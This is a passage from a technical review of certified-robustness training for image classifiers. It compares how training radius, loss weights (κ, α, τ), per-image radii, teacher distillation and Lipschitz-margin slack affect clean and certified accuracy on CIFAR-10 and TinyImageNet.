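| 2/255, SABR | 1.14 (83.10 / 60.03) | 1.55 (81.96 / 64.11) | 1.53 (79.90 / 64.49) |
| 2/255, IBP | 1.25 (75.26 / 54.29) | 1.03 (71.40 / 55.54) | 1.00 (69.18 / 55.99) |
| 8/255, MTL-IBP | 1.00 (58.82 / 32.55) | 1.00 (55.03 / 34.72) | 1.10 (51.87 / 35.74) |
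| 8/255, SABR | 1.46 (59.12 / 28.68) | 1.48 (58.12 / 31.55) | 1.00 (54.93 / 34.96) |
| 8/255, IBP | 1.01 (62.20 / 28.33) | 1.00 (56.87 / 32.83) | 1.47 (50.98 / 35.35) |

No single ratio of training radius to test radius is best. MTL-IBP's training radius stays within 17% of the test radius for both test radii. For IBP at 8/255, the setting with the large ratio has the highest certified accuracy. As one would expect, it certifies 2.5 points more than the middle setting but has 5.9 points less clean accuracy. For SABR at the same radius, the settings with large ratios instead have higher clean accuracy.

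The definition of SABR explains part of this puzzle. Its interval box is a fraction τ of the training radius, so the ratio of training radius to test radius means little without τ. Multiplying the ratio by τ gives the size of the box relative to the test radius. At 8/255, this product is 0.44, 0.50 and 0.50 from left to right in the table, so the boxes were nearly the same size, and the larger ratio mainly let the attack place them further from the original image. At 2/255, the product is 0.014, 0.019 and 0.044, so it rises with certified accuracy even though the ratio does not.

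MTL-IBP has a similar complication because, as Mao and colleagues note, at 2/255 it uses a larger radius for its attack term than for its interval term. The settings Kaulen and colleagues found at 2/255 multiply the attack radius by a separate factor of 1.9 to 2.3. A paper that reports only one training radius for such a method therefore describes the training incompletely.

Other hyperparameters changed along with the ratio. The IBP setting with a ratio of 1.47 also gave the clean loss less weight than the other two at 8/255. The first two SABR settings at 2/255 are closer to a controlled comparison, because they share τ and have similar attack radii. The one with a ratio of 1.55 had certified accuracy 4.1 points higher and clean accuracy 1.1 points lower than the one with a ratio of 1.14. But their learning rates differ almost eightfold, so this pair doesn't isolate the effect of the radius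 either.

Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much each setting contributes to the variation in predicted accuracy across the whole search. The ratio was influential for SABR on every benchmark and for MTL-IBP on many of them. For IBP it mattered at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet, where they report that larger ratios gave higher certified accuracy. Their three published IBP settings for TinyImageNet show the opposite pattern, since the one with the highest clean accuracy uses a ratio of 1.40 and the two with higher certified accuracy use 1.00 and 1.03. However, these settings were chosen from opposite ends of a front, so they are a poor guide to the effect of the ratio alone.

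Small differences between ratios deserve little attention because the search trained each setting only once, and retraining with other random seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. For example, the MTL-IBP settings with ratios of 1.174 and 1.168 differ by only 0.07 points in certified accuracy.

### Training below the test radius

At least seven of the 35 settings that Kaulen and colleagues published have a ratio of training radius to test radius of exactly 1.0, the lowest value allowed, and five of those are at 8/255. None of the 35 reaches the upper limit of 2.0. When an optimiser selects a value at the edge of its range, the best value may lie outside that range, so smaller training radii are worth testing, particularly at 8/255. The loose-bounds argument also supports testing them. SABR already applies its intervals to boxes smaller than the test radius, although its attack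 still ranges over the full training radius or more.

The clearest measurements of smaller training radii come from adversarial training. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of five radii and attacked every network at every radius with 20 steps of PGD. The table gives the networks' empirical accuracies in per cent under this one attack, without a verifier.

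| Training radius | Clean | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

Training at half the test radius raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points for a test radius of 2/255, 2.6 points for 4/255 and 4.4 points for 8/255. For each point of clean accuracy gained, adversarial accuracy fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points. Training at twice the test radius was a worse trade-off. It lowered both accuracies at a test radius of 2/255, and at 4/255 it raised adversarial accuracy by 0.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points.

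The trade-offs in the table may not carry over to certified training. An attack loss never overstates the worst-case loss, so adversarial training lacks one of the main reasons for choosing a smaller radius. In training with interval bounds, a smaller radius could reduce certified accuracy by less than the table suggests if a complete verifier checks the result. If IBP is the verifier, the reduction could be larger, because certification would require tight bounds at a radius where training never tightened them. Testing this would require training certified networks at, say, half and three quarters of the test radius, with the other settings retuned.

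### A separate radius for each image

A single training radius treats all images alike, although some lie much closer to a class boundary than others. Wang and colleagues found in their adversarial-training experiment that using weaker perturbations on the most fragile images left robustness almost unchanged. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) applies a related idea to interval bounds. Its method, ACERT, trains on each image at the largest radius that IBP can currently certify for it, up to a common limit ε_max.

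In the hand-worked network, the certified margin is 0.6 − 4ε, so ACERT would train that image at ε = 0.15, where the margin is zero. Deep networks have no such formula, so ACERT finds the radius numerically. The IBP margin falls continuously as the radius grows and reaches zero at one radius, which ACERT locates with a root-finding routine called Brent's method. This usually takes two to four iterations, each of which needs another pass of interval bounds through the network. If the network misclassifies an image, ACERT sets its radius to zero, which turns its robust loss into ordinary cross-entropy. If IBP can certify an image at the maximum radius, ε_max, ACERT trains it at that radius.

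The full loss is

    κ · clean loss  +  (1 − κ) · IBP loss at the image's own certified radius

where κ is the share given to the clean loss. At the certified radius the margin bound is zero, so with two classes the robust term equals log 2, or 0.69, for every image strictly between the two limits. The loss still has a useful gradient, because each training step treats the radius as fixed. Writing the certified margin as m − sε again, the certified radius is r = m/s, and a small change in the weights alters it by

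    change in r  =  (change in m − r · change in s) / s

The expression in brackets is the change in the certified margin at the fixed radius r, so a step that raises this margin also raises the certified radius. Training at a fixed radius of 0.2 would put more emphasis on lowering s, because it multiplies the change in s by 0.2 instead of 0.15. ACERT puts less emphasis on lowering s for fragile images and more as they become more robust.

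Nurlanov and colleagues compared ACERT with FastIBP, their name for Shi and colleagues' improved IBP training. They varied κ for both methods and compared networks with similar clean accuracy, which is much fairer than comparing ACERT with FastIBP's default setting. They measured robustness as the average certified radius over the test set, as a share of ε_max.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | FastIBP: average certified radius | ACERT: average certified radius |
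|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 9% of ε_max | 18% of ε_max |
| TinyImageNet | 38% | 7% of ε_max | 14% of ε_max |

Doubling the average at equal clean accuracy is a large gain, but the average doesn't determine certified accuracy at any particular radius. On CIFAR-10, an average of 18% could mean that IBP certifies 18% of the images at the full limit and none of the others, or that every correctly classified image has a certified radius of 24% of the limit. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, ε_max was 8.8/255. If it was the same here, the average radius is about 1.6/255, and IBP can certify at most 20% of the images at 8/255. Plain IBP in the search by Kaulen and colleagues certified 28.33% at that radius, with clean accuracy of 62.20%. ACERT therefore looks more useful for keeping clean accuracy high with modest certificates than for reaching a large fixed radius.

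ACERT's objective differs from certified accuracy because it rewards increases in an image's certified radius both below and above the test radius. If the test radius is 2/255, certified accuracy counts an image that a verifier can certify only up to 1.9/255 as a failure, and it does not improve when the radius of an image already certified at 3/255 grows. ACERT's objective is sensible when the size of future perturbations is unknown, but less sensible when a specification names one radius.

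The comparison with newer methods is weaker. Nurlanov and colleagues report that FastIBP with a tuned κ performs much like SABR, but they verified every network with IBP, and SABR's networks depend on stronger verifiers. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained SABR with its published setting for 2/255, the incomplete verifier CROWN certified 46.29% of the test images, compared with 62.84% under complete verification in the original paper.

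ACERT also needs a schedule. If the limit starts at its final value, images with large certified radii early in training can over-regularise the network. Nurlanov and colleagues therefore raise the limit gradually from zero. When they removed the schedule on CIFAR-10, the combined score for accuracy and robustness fell for every method they tried, but least for ACERT.

### One network for several radii

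Hou and Liu drew a random radius from a uniform distribution at each step of adversarial training, instead of fixing one. The network reached 87.59% clean accuracy and withstood PGD on 39.21% of images at 8/255. Both figures lie between those of the networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255 alone, so mixing the radii had much the same effect as picking an intermediate one.

The Threat Conditional Network takes the radius as an extra input. A small added network converts the radius into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's intermediate layers, so all radii share most weights and only these adjustments vary. Training samples the radius from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with extra probability on zero. The additions increase the number of parameters by 4.6%.

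On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this network had 93.85% clean accuracy and withstood the attack on 80.49% of images at 2/255 and 45.16% at 8/255. The specialised networks trained at those two radii reached 79.28% and 43.10%. The approach worked less well on TinyImageNet. With a larger network, a Wide ResNet, the conditional model withstood the attack on only 21.82% of images at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for the network trained at that radius.

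These results are all empirical. Each value of the extra input also gives a different classifier, and the 93.85% and the 45.16% come from different ones. Certifying such a model would require fixing the extra input and measuring both clean and certified accuracy at that value. The user would still need to choose a radius, but could do so after training.

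## How do the loss weights in interval-based training set the trade-off?

Networks trained with the same method at nearly the same radius can differ in accuracy. For a test radius of 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues published two IBP settings whose training radii are within 1% of each other. One gave 62.20% clean and 28.33% certified accuracy, and the other gave 56.87% and 32.83%. Their learning rates and schedules were similar. The most obvious difference was the final weight on the clean loss, which was about 0.72 for the setting with higher clean accuracy and 0.50 for the other.

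All the leading interval-based methods have a control like this. Papers define it differently, and some use the same letter for different quantities.

### κ: clean loss against interval loss

The loss for IBP training is

    κ · clean loss  +  (1 − κ) · IBP loss

Setting κ = 1 gives ordinary training on the clean loss, and κ = 0 uses only the IBP loss, which is computed from the interval bounds. In the hand-worked network at ε = 0.2, the clean loss is 0.44 and the IBP loss is 0.80, so κ = 0.5 gives a combined loss of 0.62. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) puts κ on the IBP loss instead, so a κ of 0.9 in that paper is 0.1 here.

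Raising κ has much the same effect as reducing the training radius. The certified margin is again roughly m − sε, where m is the clean margin and s is the rate at which the bound falls as ε grows. Raising m reduces both terms of the loss, but lowering s reduces only the IBP term. With κ = 0 and ε = 0.2, lowering s by one unit helps as much as raising m by 0.2. For the hand-worked image, the equivalent increase in m is only 0.12 at κ = 0.5 and 0.03 at κ = 0.89, the same as when training with κ = 0 at radii of 0.12 and 0.03. The equivalent radius depends on the image's current margins, so no general formula converts κ into a radius.

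Early IBP methods started with the clean loss and lowered κ to 0.5 or 0 during the ramp-up. Shi and colleagues dropped this transition and trained on the IBP loss alone after the warm-up epochs. Kaulen and colleagues restored it and used their optimiser to set both the starting value of κ and a multiplier that determines its final value. The table gives the final κ for three points on each IBP front.

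| Dataset and test radius | Highest clean accuracy | Middle of the front | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

These figures are the published start values multiplied by the published end values, assuming that the "end" value is the multiplier. The end value exceeds the start value in four of the 18 IBP and CROWN-IBP settings, but the search did not allow κ itself to end above its start value. If the published end values were κ itself, κ would end at 0.64 or above in every cell.

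On either reading, κ stays well above zero. At 2/255, the setting with κ = 0.89 reached 75.26% clean and 54.29% certified accuracy, while Shi and colleagues' published network, trained with κ = 0, had 66.84% and 52.85%. The optimiser also changed the warm-up, the learning rate and other settings, so the 8.4-point gain in clean accuracy can't be attributed to κ alone. The gain was smaller when certified accuracy had priority. With κ = 0.18, the network matched the 55.99% certified accuracy that Mao and colleagues got with κ = 0, and its clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher. In the analysis of hyperparameter importance, the start and end values of κ explained much of the variation in predicted accuracy on every benchmark.

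CROWN-IBP uses the same κ and adds a second weight, β. It computes the hidden-layer bounds with IBP and the output bounds with CROWN's tighter relaxation, and β sets how much these tighter bounds count relative to plain IBP. Training starts with β = 1. The selected final values were between 0.87 and 1 at radius 2/255, and between 0 and 0.06 at 8/255. The tighter bounds therefore remained useful throughout training at the small radius, but only at the start at the large one.

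### τ: the size of SABR's box

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced SABR, which uses a PGD attack to find a point with high loss. SABR then moves this point inwards, if necessary, until a box of half-width τ·ε around it fits inside the ball, and computes the IBP loss over that box alone. Here τ is the fraction of ε, as in the settings of Kaulen and colleagues, whereas Müller and colleagues write λ for this fraction and τ for the half-width itself.

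Suppose ε = 0.2 and τ = 0.25 in the hand-worked network, and the attack finds one of the worst points, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.2. The box has a half-width of 0.05, so its centre must lie within 0.15 of the original image. SABR therefore moves the point to x2 = 0.25. IBP gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the margin, and the loss is 0.64. Over the full ball, the bound is −0.2 and the loss is 0.80. For other values of τ, the bound is 0.2 − 0.4τ, so the loss rises smoothly from the attack loss at τ = 0 to the ordinary IBP loss at τ = 1.

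In deep networks, shrinking the box reduces the interval width at the output more than proportionally. A linear layer multiplies every width by a fixed factor, which was between 10 and 100 for most layers that Müller and colleagues measured. A ReLU layer's effect depends on the size of the box. If the box is very small, each neuron is either active or inactive throughout, so the layer passes on only the widths of the active neurons. A very large box makes nearly every neuron unstable, and the layer passes on about half of the total width.

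Trained networks have more inactive neurons than active ones. If 20% are active, a ReLU layer multiplies the average width by 0.2 for a tiny box and 0.5 for a huge one. Across CNN7's six ReLU layers, these extremes differ by a factor of 244. Müller and colleagues prove that when most neurons in a single layer are inactive, the average output width grows faster than the input width.

### α: mixing an attack with interval bounds

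MTL-IBP combines two separate losses:

    (1 − α) · attack loss  +  α · IBP loss

De Palma and colleagues call a loss "expressive" if one parameter raises it continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss. They show that SABR has this property and propose three simpler losses that also have it. MTL-IBP averages the two losses, CC-IBP averages the margins before computing a single cross-entropy loss, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses.

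The table compares them when an attack has found a margin of 0.4, as the weak attack did in the hand-worked network. The first column uses that network's IBP margin, and the second uses an invented one of −500, which a deep network could have if training has barely narrowed its intervals.

| Loss | α = 0.5, IBP margin −0.2 | α = 0.001, IBP margin −500 |
|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.644 | 0.745 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.656 | 1.013 |
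| Exp-IBP | 0.640 | 0.517 |

When the attack loss and the IBP loss are similar, the three formulas give almost the same result. When the IBP loss is far larger than the attack loss, a weight of α = 0.001 can nearly double MTL-IBP's loss but has almost no effect on Exp-IBP's. A value of α that works for one of these losses is therefore only a rough guide for another.

After tuning, the choice of formula mattered little. Kaulen and colleagues compared CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP on CIFAR-10 using incomplete verification. At a radius of 2/255, CC-IBP was slightly better at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy, with Exp-IBP a little behind both. At 8/255, the three performed about equally well, with MTL-IBP slightly ahead.

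Melis and colleagues describe TAPS as splitting the network in two and training the first part with IBP and the second with an attack, so that the attack's underestimate offsets some of IBP's overestimate. The balance between the two depends on where the split falls. STAPS does the same but starts from a small box like SABR's. The better of the two methods reached 77.05% clean and 64.21% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 49.96% and 35.25% at 8/255. Both take a lot of compute because they run a separate attack for every class.

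### Unsound losses and valid certificates

A sound training loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss. The IBP loss is sound, but the MTL-IBP and SABR losses may not be, because their attacks can miss the worst point. In the hand-worked network at ε = 0.2, the worst-case loss is 0.60. With the weak attack and α = 0.01, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.52, and it stays below the worst-case loss until α reaches 0.30. The SABR loss is also too low, at 0.55, with τ = 0.1 and a box around the weak attack's point.

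The final certificate is valid even if the training loss is unsound, because the proof doesn't use the loss. After training, a verifier takes the fixed weights and bounds the outputs over the whole ball of radius ε_test around an image. It certifies the image if those bounds prove that the class cannot change. An unsound loss can still reduce the number of images for which this proof succeeds.

The MTL-IBP loss becomes less useful for monitoring training, because a low value may mean either that the network is robust or that the attack was weak. For this reason, Melis and colleagues averaged the network's weights over the course of training instead of picking the network with the lowest loss.

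Choosing τ and α from the accuracies measured after verification is safer than choosing them to make the loss a closer estimate of the true worst case. De Palma and colleagues found that for SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, better approximations did not necessarily produce better combinations of clean and certified accuracy.

### The radius of the attack

One of the SABR settings that Kaulen and colleagues selected for 2/255 has τ = 0.012 and a training radius 1.547 times the test radius. The half-width of the box is therefore

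    0.012 × 1.547 × 2/255  ≈  0.037/255

Although the training radius is 3.1/255, the intervals start with a radius of less than a twentieth of one step in a pixel's colour value. This is about 54 times smaller than in ordinary IBP training at 2/255.

The same setting also scales the attack radius by 2.85, but Kaulen and colleagues don't specify whether this factor multiplies the test radius or the training radius. The attack radius is 5.7/255 in the first case and 8.8/255 in the second. For the SABR setting with the highest clean accuracy, the corresponding figures are 5.3/255 and 6.0/255. The two settings use the same τ, but their attack radii are similar only if the factor multiplies the test radius. Anyone reproducing the results would need to check the code to see which radius is used.

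In SABR, as Müller and colleagues define it, the box must lie inside the training ball, so increasing the attack radius mostly pushes the box towards the edge. MTL-IBP has no such constraint, so a larger attack radius raises its loss directly. In the hand-worked network, an exact attack at radius 0.4 finds a margin of −0.2, which is also the IBP bound at radius 0.2. With α = 0.002, increasing the attack radius from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the total loss from 0.60 to 0.80. The IBP term contributes only about 0.0016 to either total.

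At 2/255, the selected MTL-IBP settings use a very small α and roughly double the attack radius. At 8/255, all three settings use a much larger α and an attack factor of 1. Copying the α of 0.002 from one of the 2/255 settings without its attack factor would therefore make training much weaker.

### Why the best weights change with the radius

The table gives the ranges of α and τ in the settings that Kaulen and colleagues published. The last column is the half-width of SABR's box, calculated as above.

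| Dataset and test radius | MTL-IBP: α | SABR: τ | SABR: half-width of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001/255 to 0.004/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.012 to 0.029 | 0.03/255 to 0.09/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.216 to 0.5 | 0.305 to 0.5 | 3.6/255 to 4.0/255 |

On CIFAR-10, the test radius grows by a factor of 4, but the box grows by a factor of 45 to 130, depending on which points you compare on the two fronts. Melis and colleagues tuned α by hand for their method and found a similar pattern, with α at 0.01 for a radius of 2/255 and 0.5 for 8/255. On MNIST, they used 0.0075 for a radius of 0.1 and 0.5 for 0.3.

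The likely reason is that a complete verifier can compensate for loose bounds better at a small radius than at a large one. At a small radius few neurons are unstable, so branch and bound can settle many images on which the fast bounds fail, and training can leave those bounds fairly loose. At a large radius there are too many unstable neurons to split, so the bounds have to be tightened during training. De Palma and colleagues advise using a larger α when the verifier is less precise or the verification problem is harder.

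Published results for MTL-IBP fit this explanation. Complete verification raised certified accuracy from 51.35% to 63.24% at 2/255, but only from 34.64% to 35.44% at 8/255. However, the small gain at 8/255 is partly a result of the large α, since a stronger verifier can certify few additional inputs when a network has been trained to have tight interval bounds. Older methods provide some independent support. De Palma and colleagues report that methods based on adversarial training that only modestly encouraged verifiability did well at small radii and worse elsewhere.

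The search covered values from 0.001 to 0.5 for both α and τ, and some of the selected values were at the upper limit. At 8/255, α reached 0.5 in the middle of MTL-IBP's front, and τ reached 0.5 at the point on SABR's front with the highest certified accuracy. Larger values might certify more images, but probably only slightly more. Both methods become IBP training at a value of 1, and Mao and colleagues' IBP network had 48.51% clean and 35.28% certified accuracy, lower than the 51.87% and 35.74% that MTL-IBP reached with α = 0.488.

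The lower limit of 0.001 matters more for clean accuracy. To the three decimals published, α and τ both reach it on TinyImageNet, and α reaches it on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Even smaller values might keep more clean accuracy. The search may also have ranked small values too low, because it used fast incomplete verifiers. For the ten MTL-IBP settings at 2/255 that went through complete verification, the rank correlation between certified accuracy under incomplete and complete verification was only 0.33, compared with 0.98 at 8/255.

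Across all benchmarks, α for MTL-IBP and τ for SABR were among the most important hyperparameters. For SABR, the number of attack steps and the attack radius also had a large influence. To test the effect of varying only α, Kaulen and colleagues kept the other published MTL-IBP settings fixed and tried 20 values of α between 10⁻⁶ and 1. The resulting front was about as good as the full search's at 8/255, but the full search could do better at 2/255. Varying only α is therefore a reasonable first step for someone who already has a good setting, especially at the larger radius.

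### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 change the adversarial part of the loss by using an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture as the student. Such teachers have much higher clean accuracy than certified networks, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. Both methods aim to have the student learn the teacher's classifications while the interval bounds keep it verifiable.

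AD-CERT is the method with which Melis and colleagues trained the student network described earlier. Its loss has the same form as MTL-IBP's:

    (1 − α) · distance from the teacher's probabilities  +  α · IBP loss

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It compares the teacher's probabilities for the unmodified image with the student's probabilities for the attacked image. Its gradient with respect to the student's weights is the same as in adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label.

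The teacher's soft labels give the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 80% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the loss is lowest when the margin between the student's two scores is ln(8), or about 2.1. With an ordinary label, the loss would keep falling however large the margin grew. The IBP term still uses ordinary labels, so some pressure towards larger margins remains.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) proposes CC-DIST, which compares student and teacher features instead of probabilities. The features are the values that enter the network's last linear layer. CC-DIST adds a distance between these features to the CC-IBP loss, and α controls both parts.

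For each feature, the method computes an IBP interval for the student and moves both ends towards the student's value at the attacked point, multiplying their distances from that value by α. It then penalises the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end. Suppose the teacher's value is 1.0, the student's value under attack is 0.8, and the student's IBP interval runs from 0.2 to 1.4. With α = 0.5, the interval becomes 0.5 to 1.1, and the penalty is 0.25. The penalty would be 0.04 at α = 0 and 0.64 at α = 1.

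The table gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent. The first three result columns contain the main published figures. For the last two columns, Melis and colleagues trained both distillation methods with the same teacher, code, verifier and hyperparameters.

| Benchmark | MTL-IBP | CC-DIST | AD-CERT | CC-DIST, shared set-up | AD-CERT, shared set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 81.04 / 59.80 | 79.21 / 65.20 |
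| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 54.32 / 34.55 | 53.49 / 35.60 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 43.79 / 23.57 | 41.38 / 27.68 |

The largest gain that Melis and colleagues report over feature distillation (CC-DIST) is 5.40 points of certified accuracy at 2/255, from 59.80% to 65.20%. The lead over CC-DIST's published result is only 0.48 points. In the shared set-up, which used hyperparameters chosen for AD-CERT, CC-DIST's certified accuracy was 4.8 points below its published value. Melis and colleagues note that α and the penalty on large weights matched the original CC-DIST settings, and that the main remaining difference was the teacher. They acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

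In the shared set-up at 2/255, CC-DIST withstood AutoAttack on 69.97% of images and AD-CERT on 68.38%, so CC-DIST's lower certified accuracy probably comes from looser bounds rather than weaker robustness. The 5.40-point gap in certified accuracy is good evidence that AD-CERT is easier to verify in that configuration, but weak evidence that distilling probabilities is better in general.

In published results, CC-DIST's clean accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points higher than AD-CERT's on all three benchmarks, and it loses less than half a point of certified accuracy. That makes it more attractive for preserving clean accuracy. But tuning can matter as much as using a teacher network. On TinyImageNet, the MTL-IBP network that Kaulen and colleagues tuned reached 30.67% certified accuracy and 39.75% clean accuracy.

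On MNIST, AD-CERT improves certified accuracy over earlier methods by 0.03 percentage points or less. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, it averaged 35.78% certified accuracy over three training runs, compared with 35.05% for MTL-IBP, whose standard deviation was 0.90 points. SortNet, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, had already reached 40.39% certified accuracy at this radius, with 54.84% clean accuracy.

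It is also unclear how much the teacher's robustness matters. De Palma found it essential for CC-DIST, but when Melis and colleagues gave AD-CERT an ordinarily trained teacher at 8/255, certified accuracy fell by only half a point and clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Even with the robust teacher, most of the loss in clean accuracy from certification remained at this radius, with the teacher at 73.55% and its student at 53.69%.

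## What does the slack parameter do in Lipschitz-margin training?

The loss in Lipschitz-margin training has to balance correcting images that fall short of the required margin against widening margins that are already sufficient. In the calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss, the slack p and the training radius together set this balance.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

The certified ℓ2 radius of m/(√2·K) follows from how far a perturbation δ can move two scores relative to each other. The whole vector of scores changes by at most K·‖δ‖, and the margin changes by the difference between two entries of that change. Two numbers whose squares add up to at most (K‖δ‖)² differ by at most √2·K‖δ‖. Therefore

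    margin after the perturbation  ≥  m − √2·K·‖δ‖

which stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below that radius. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, states the result for general ℓp norms. With a separate K for the difference between each pair of scores, the certified radius is the smallest ratio of margin to K over all rival classes.

The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that certification takes a single forward pass once K is known. Almost every feed-forward network has a finite K, but it is hard to find a bound on K that is small enough, relative to the margins, for the certificates to be useful.

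Most methods multiply the layers' spectral norms, which are the largest factors by which the weight matrices can stretch a vector. In the hand-worked network, the first layer stretches every vector by √2 and nothing after it stretches further, so K = √2 and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.6/2 = 0.3. This is also the true distance to the decision boundary. The product is exact here because the first weight matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, which stretches all directions equally. With other matrices, the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most, so the product overstates K. This is why many Lipschitz networks use orthogonal weights.

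### GloRo and the shrinking constant

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) introduced GloRo, which builds the certificate into the loss. GloRo takes the score of each class other than the predicted one and adds ε_train times the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two classes' scores. The added amount is the most that the class could gain on the predicted class after a perturbation of length ε_train. The highest of these raised scores becomes the score of an artificial class. The correct class scores higher than the artificial one exactly when the image has a certificate at the training radius.

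In the hand-worked network, the scores are 1.0 and 0.4, and the Lipschitz constant K of their difference is 2. At a training radius of 0.2, the artificial class scores 0.4 + 0.2·2 = 0.8, which raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.44 to 0.86. Training can lower this loss by widening the margin or reducing K.

After training, GloRo networks had a bound on K several orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary networks. They also outperformed BCP, which trains and certifies with tighter, local Lipschitz bounds, so the looser bound gave the better training objective, as it does with IBP.

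Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, argue that losses of this kind can make K too small. A simplified version with two classes shows how. Let K bound the change in the margin, and let d = m/K be the certified radius of an image. Raising the rival's score by ε·K gives the loss

    log(1 + e^(−K·(d − ε)))

Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes K but not d, so training can change K without moving the decision boundary. Suppose some images are certified to 0.1 beyond the training radius and the rest fall 0.1 short of it. The average loss is lowest at K = 6.9 if two thirds of the images are beyond the radius, at K = 4.1 if 60% are, and at K = 0 if half are. A larger training radius leaves more images short, which lowers the best K.

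This loss changes appreciably over a distance of 1/K in input space. At K = 4.1 that distance is 0.24, so the loss is nearly the same for an image 0.1 short of the training radius and one 0.1 beyond it. Images far from the decision boundary then influence the boundary almost as much as nearby ones do, and it becomes too smooth to fit the data.

Losch and colleagues showed this on "two moons", a dataset of two interlocking crescents, one per class, that are 0.3 apart. A classifier can therefore be perfectly accurate and robust at a radius of 0.15. GloRo networks trained at this radius already lost certified accuracy, and at larger training radii their decision boundary became almost straight. Changing the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the loss, didn't help. Training can cancel the change by rescaling the scores, so the Lipschitz constant of the network and loss combined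 stayed the same.

### The calibrated loss, step by step

Losch and colleagues' calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss (CLL) takes the choice of scale away from the network. In the two-class version, the network has one output f(x), whose sign gives the predicted class. CLL first divides this output by K. The result, d, is the certified radius of a correctly classified image, and CLL counts it as negative for a misclassified one. It then subtracts the training radius and divides by a width σ:

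    loss  =  log(1 + e^(−(d − ε)/σ))

    σ  =  ε / ln((1 − p)/p)

Here ε is the training radius and p is the slack. The paper writes σ as 2ε divided by a difference of two inverse logistic functions, which simplifies to this expression. With ε = 0.15, the width σ is 0.086 at p = 0.15 and 0.022 at p = 0.001.

The slack p is the probability that the loss assigns to the correct class for an image exactly on the decision boundary, where d = 0. An image at the training radius always gets a probability of 0.5. The loss therefore rises steeply between these two points when p is small and gently when p is large.

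Because CLL divides by K, shrinking K no longer lowers this loss. A weak penalty λK² stops K from growing without limit, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed for λ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁴. K itself can then be large, and it was 709 for one CIFAR-10 network and 72 for another with almost identical accuracies. The Lipschitz constant of the network and loss combined, which is 1/σ for CLL, is more informative. On the same small architecture, it was 11.6 for CLL and 7.4 for GloRo.

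Most of the reported constants fit the printed formula only with p/2 in place of p. At ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, for example, the formula gives 1/σ = 9.2, but the reported value is 10.6, which matches p = 0.005. The exceptions are two small CIFAR-10 networks, whose constants fit p itself. Losch and colleagues also tested values of p up to 0.8, although the printed formula would make the width negative above 0.5. The printed multiclass formula subtracts 2ε from the certified distance instead of ε. For anyone reusing published values of p, the released code is therefore a safer guide than the equations.

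### How slack changes the loss on individual images

The table applies the two-class formula at a training radius of 0.15. A negative distance means that the network misclassifies the image.

| Certified distance d | Position | Loss at p = 0.15 | Loss at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | misclassified | 2.41 | 9.21 |
| 0 | on the decision boundary | 1.90 | 6.91 |
| 0.12 | just inside the required margin | 0.88 | 1.61 |
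| 0.15 | at the required margin | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.18 | just outside the required margin | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | well outside | 0.16 | 0.001 |

With low slack, the loss differs sharply between images just inside and just outside the margin. With high slack, the difference is small, and an image with twice the required distance still contributes to the loss.

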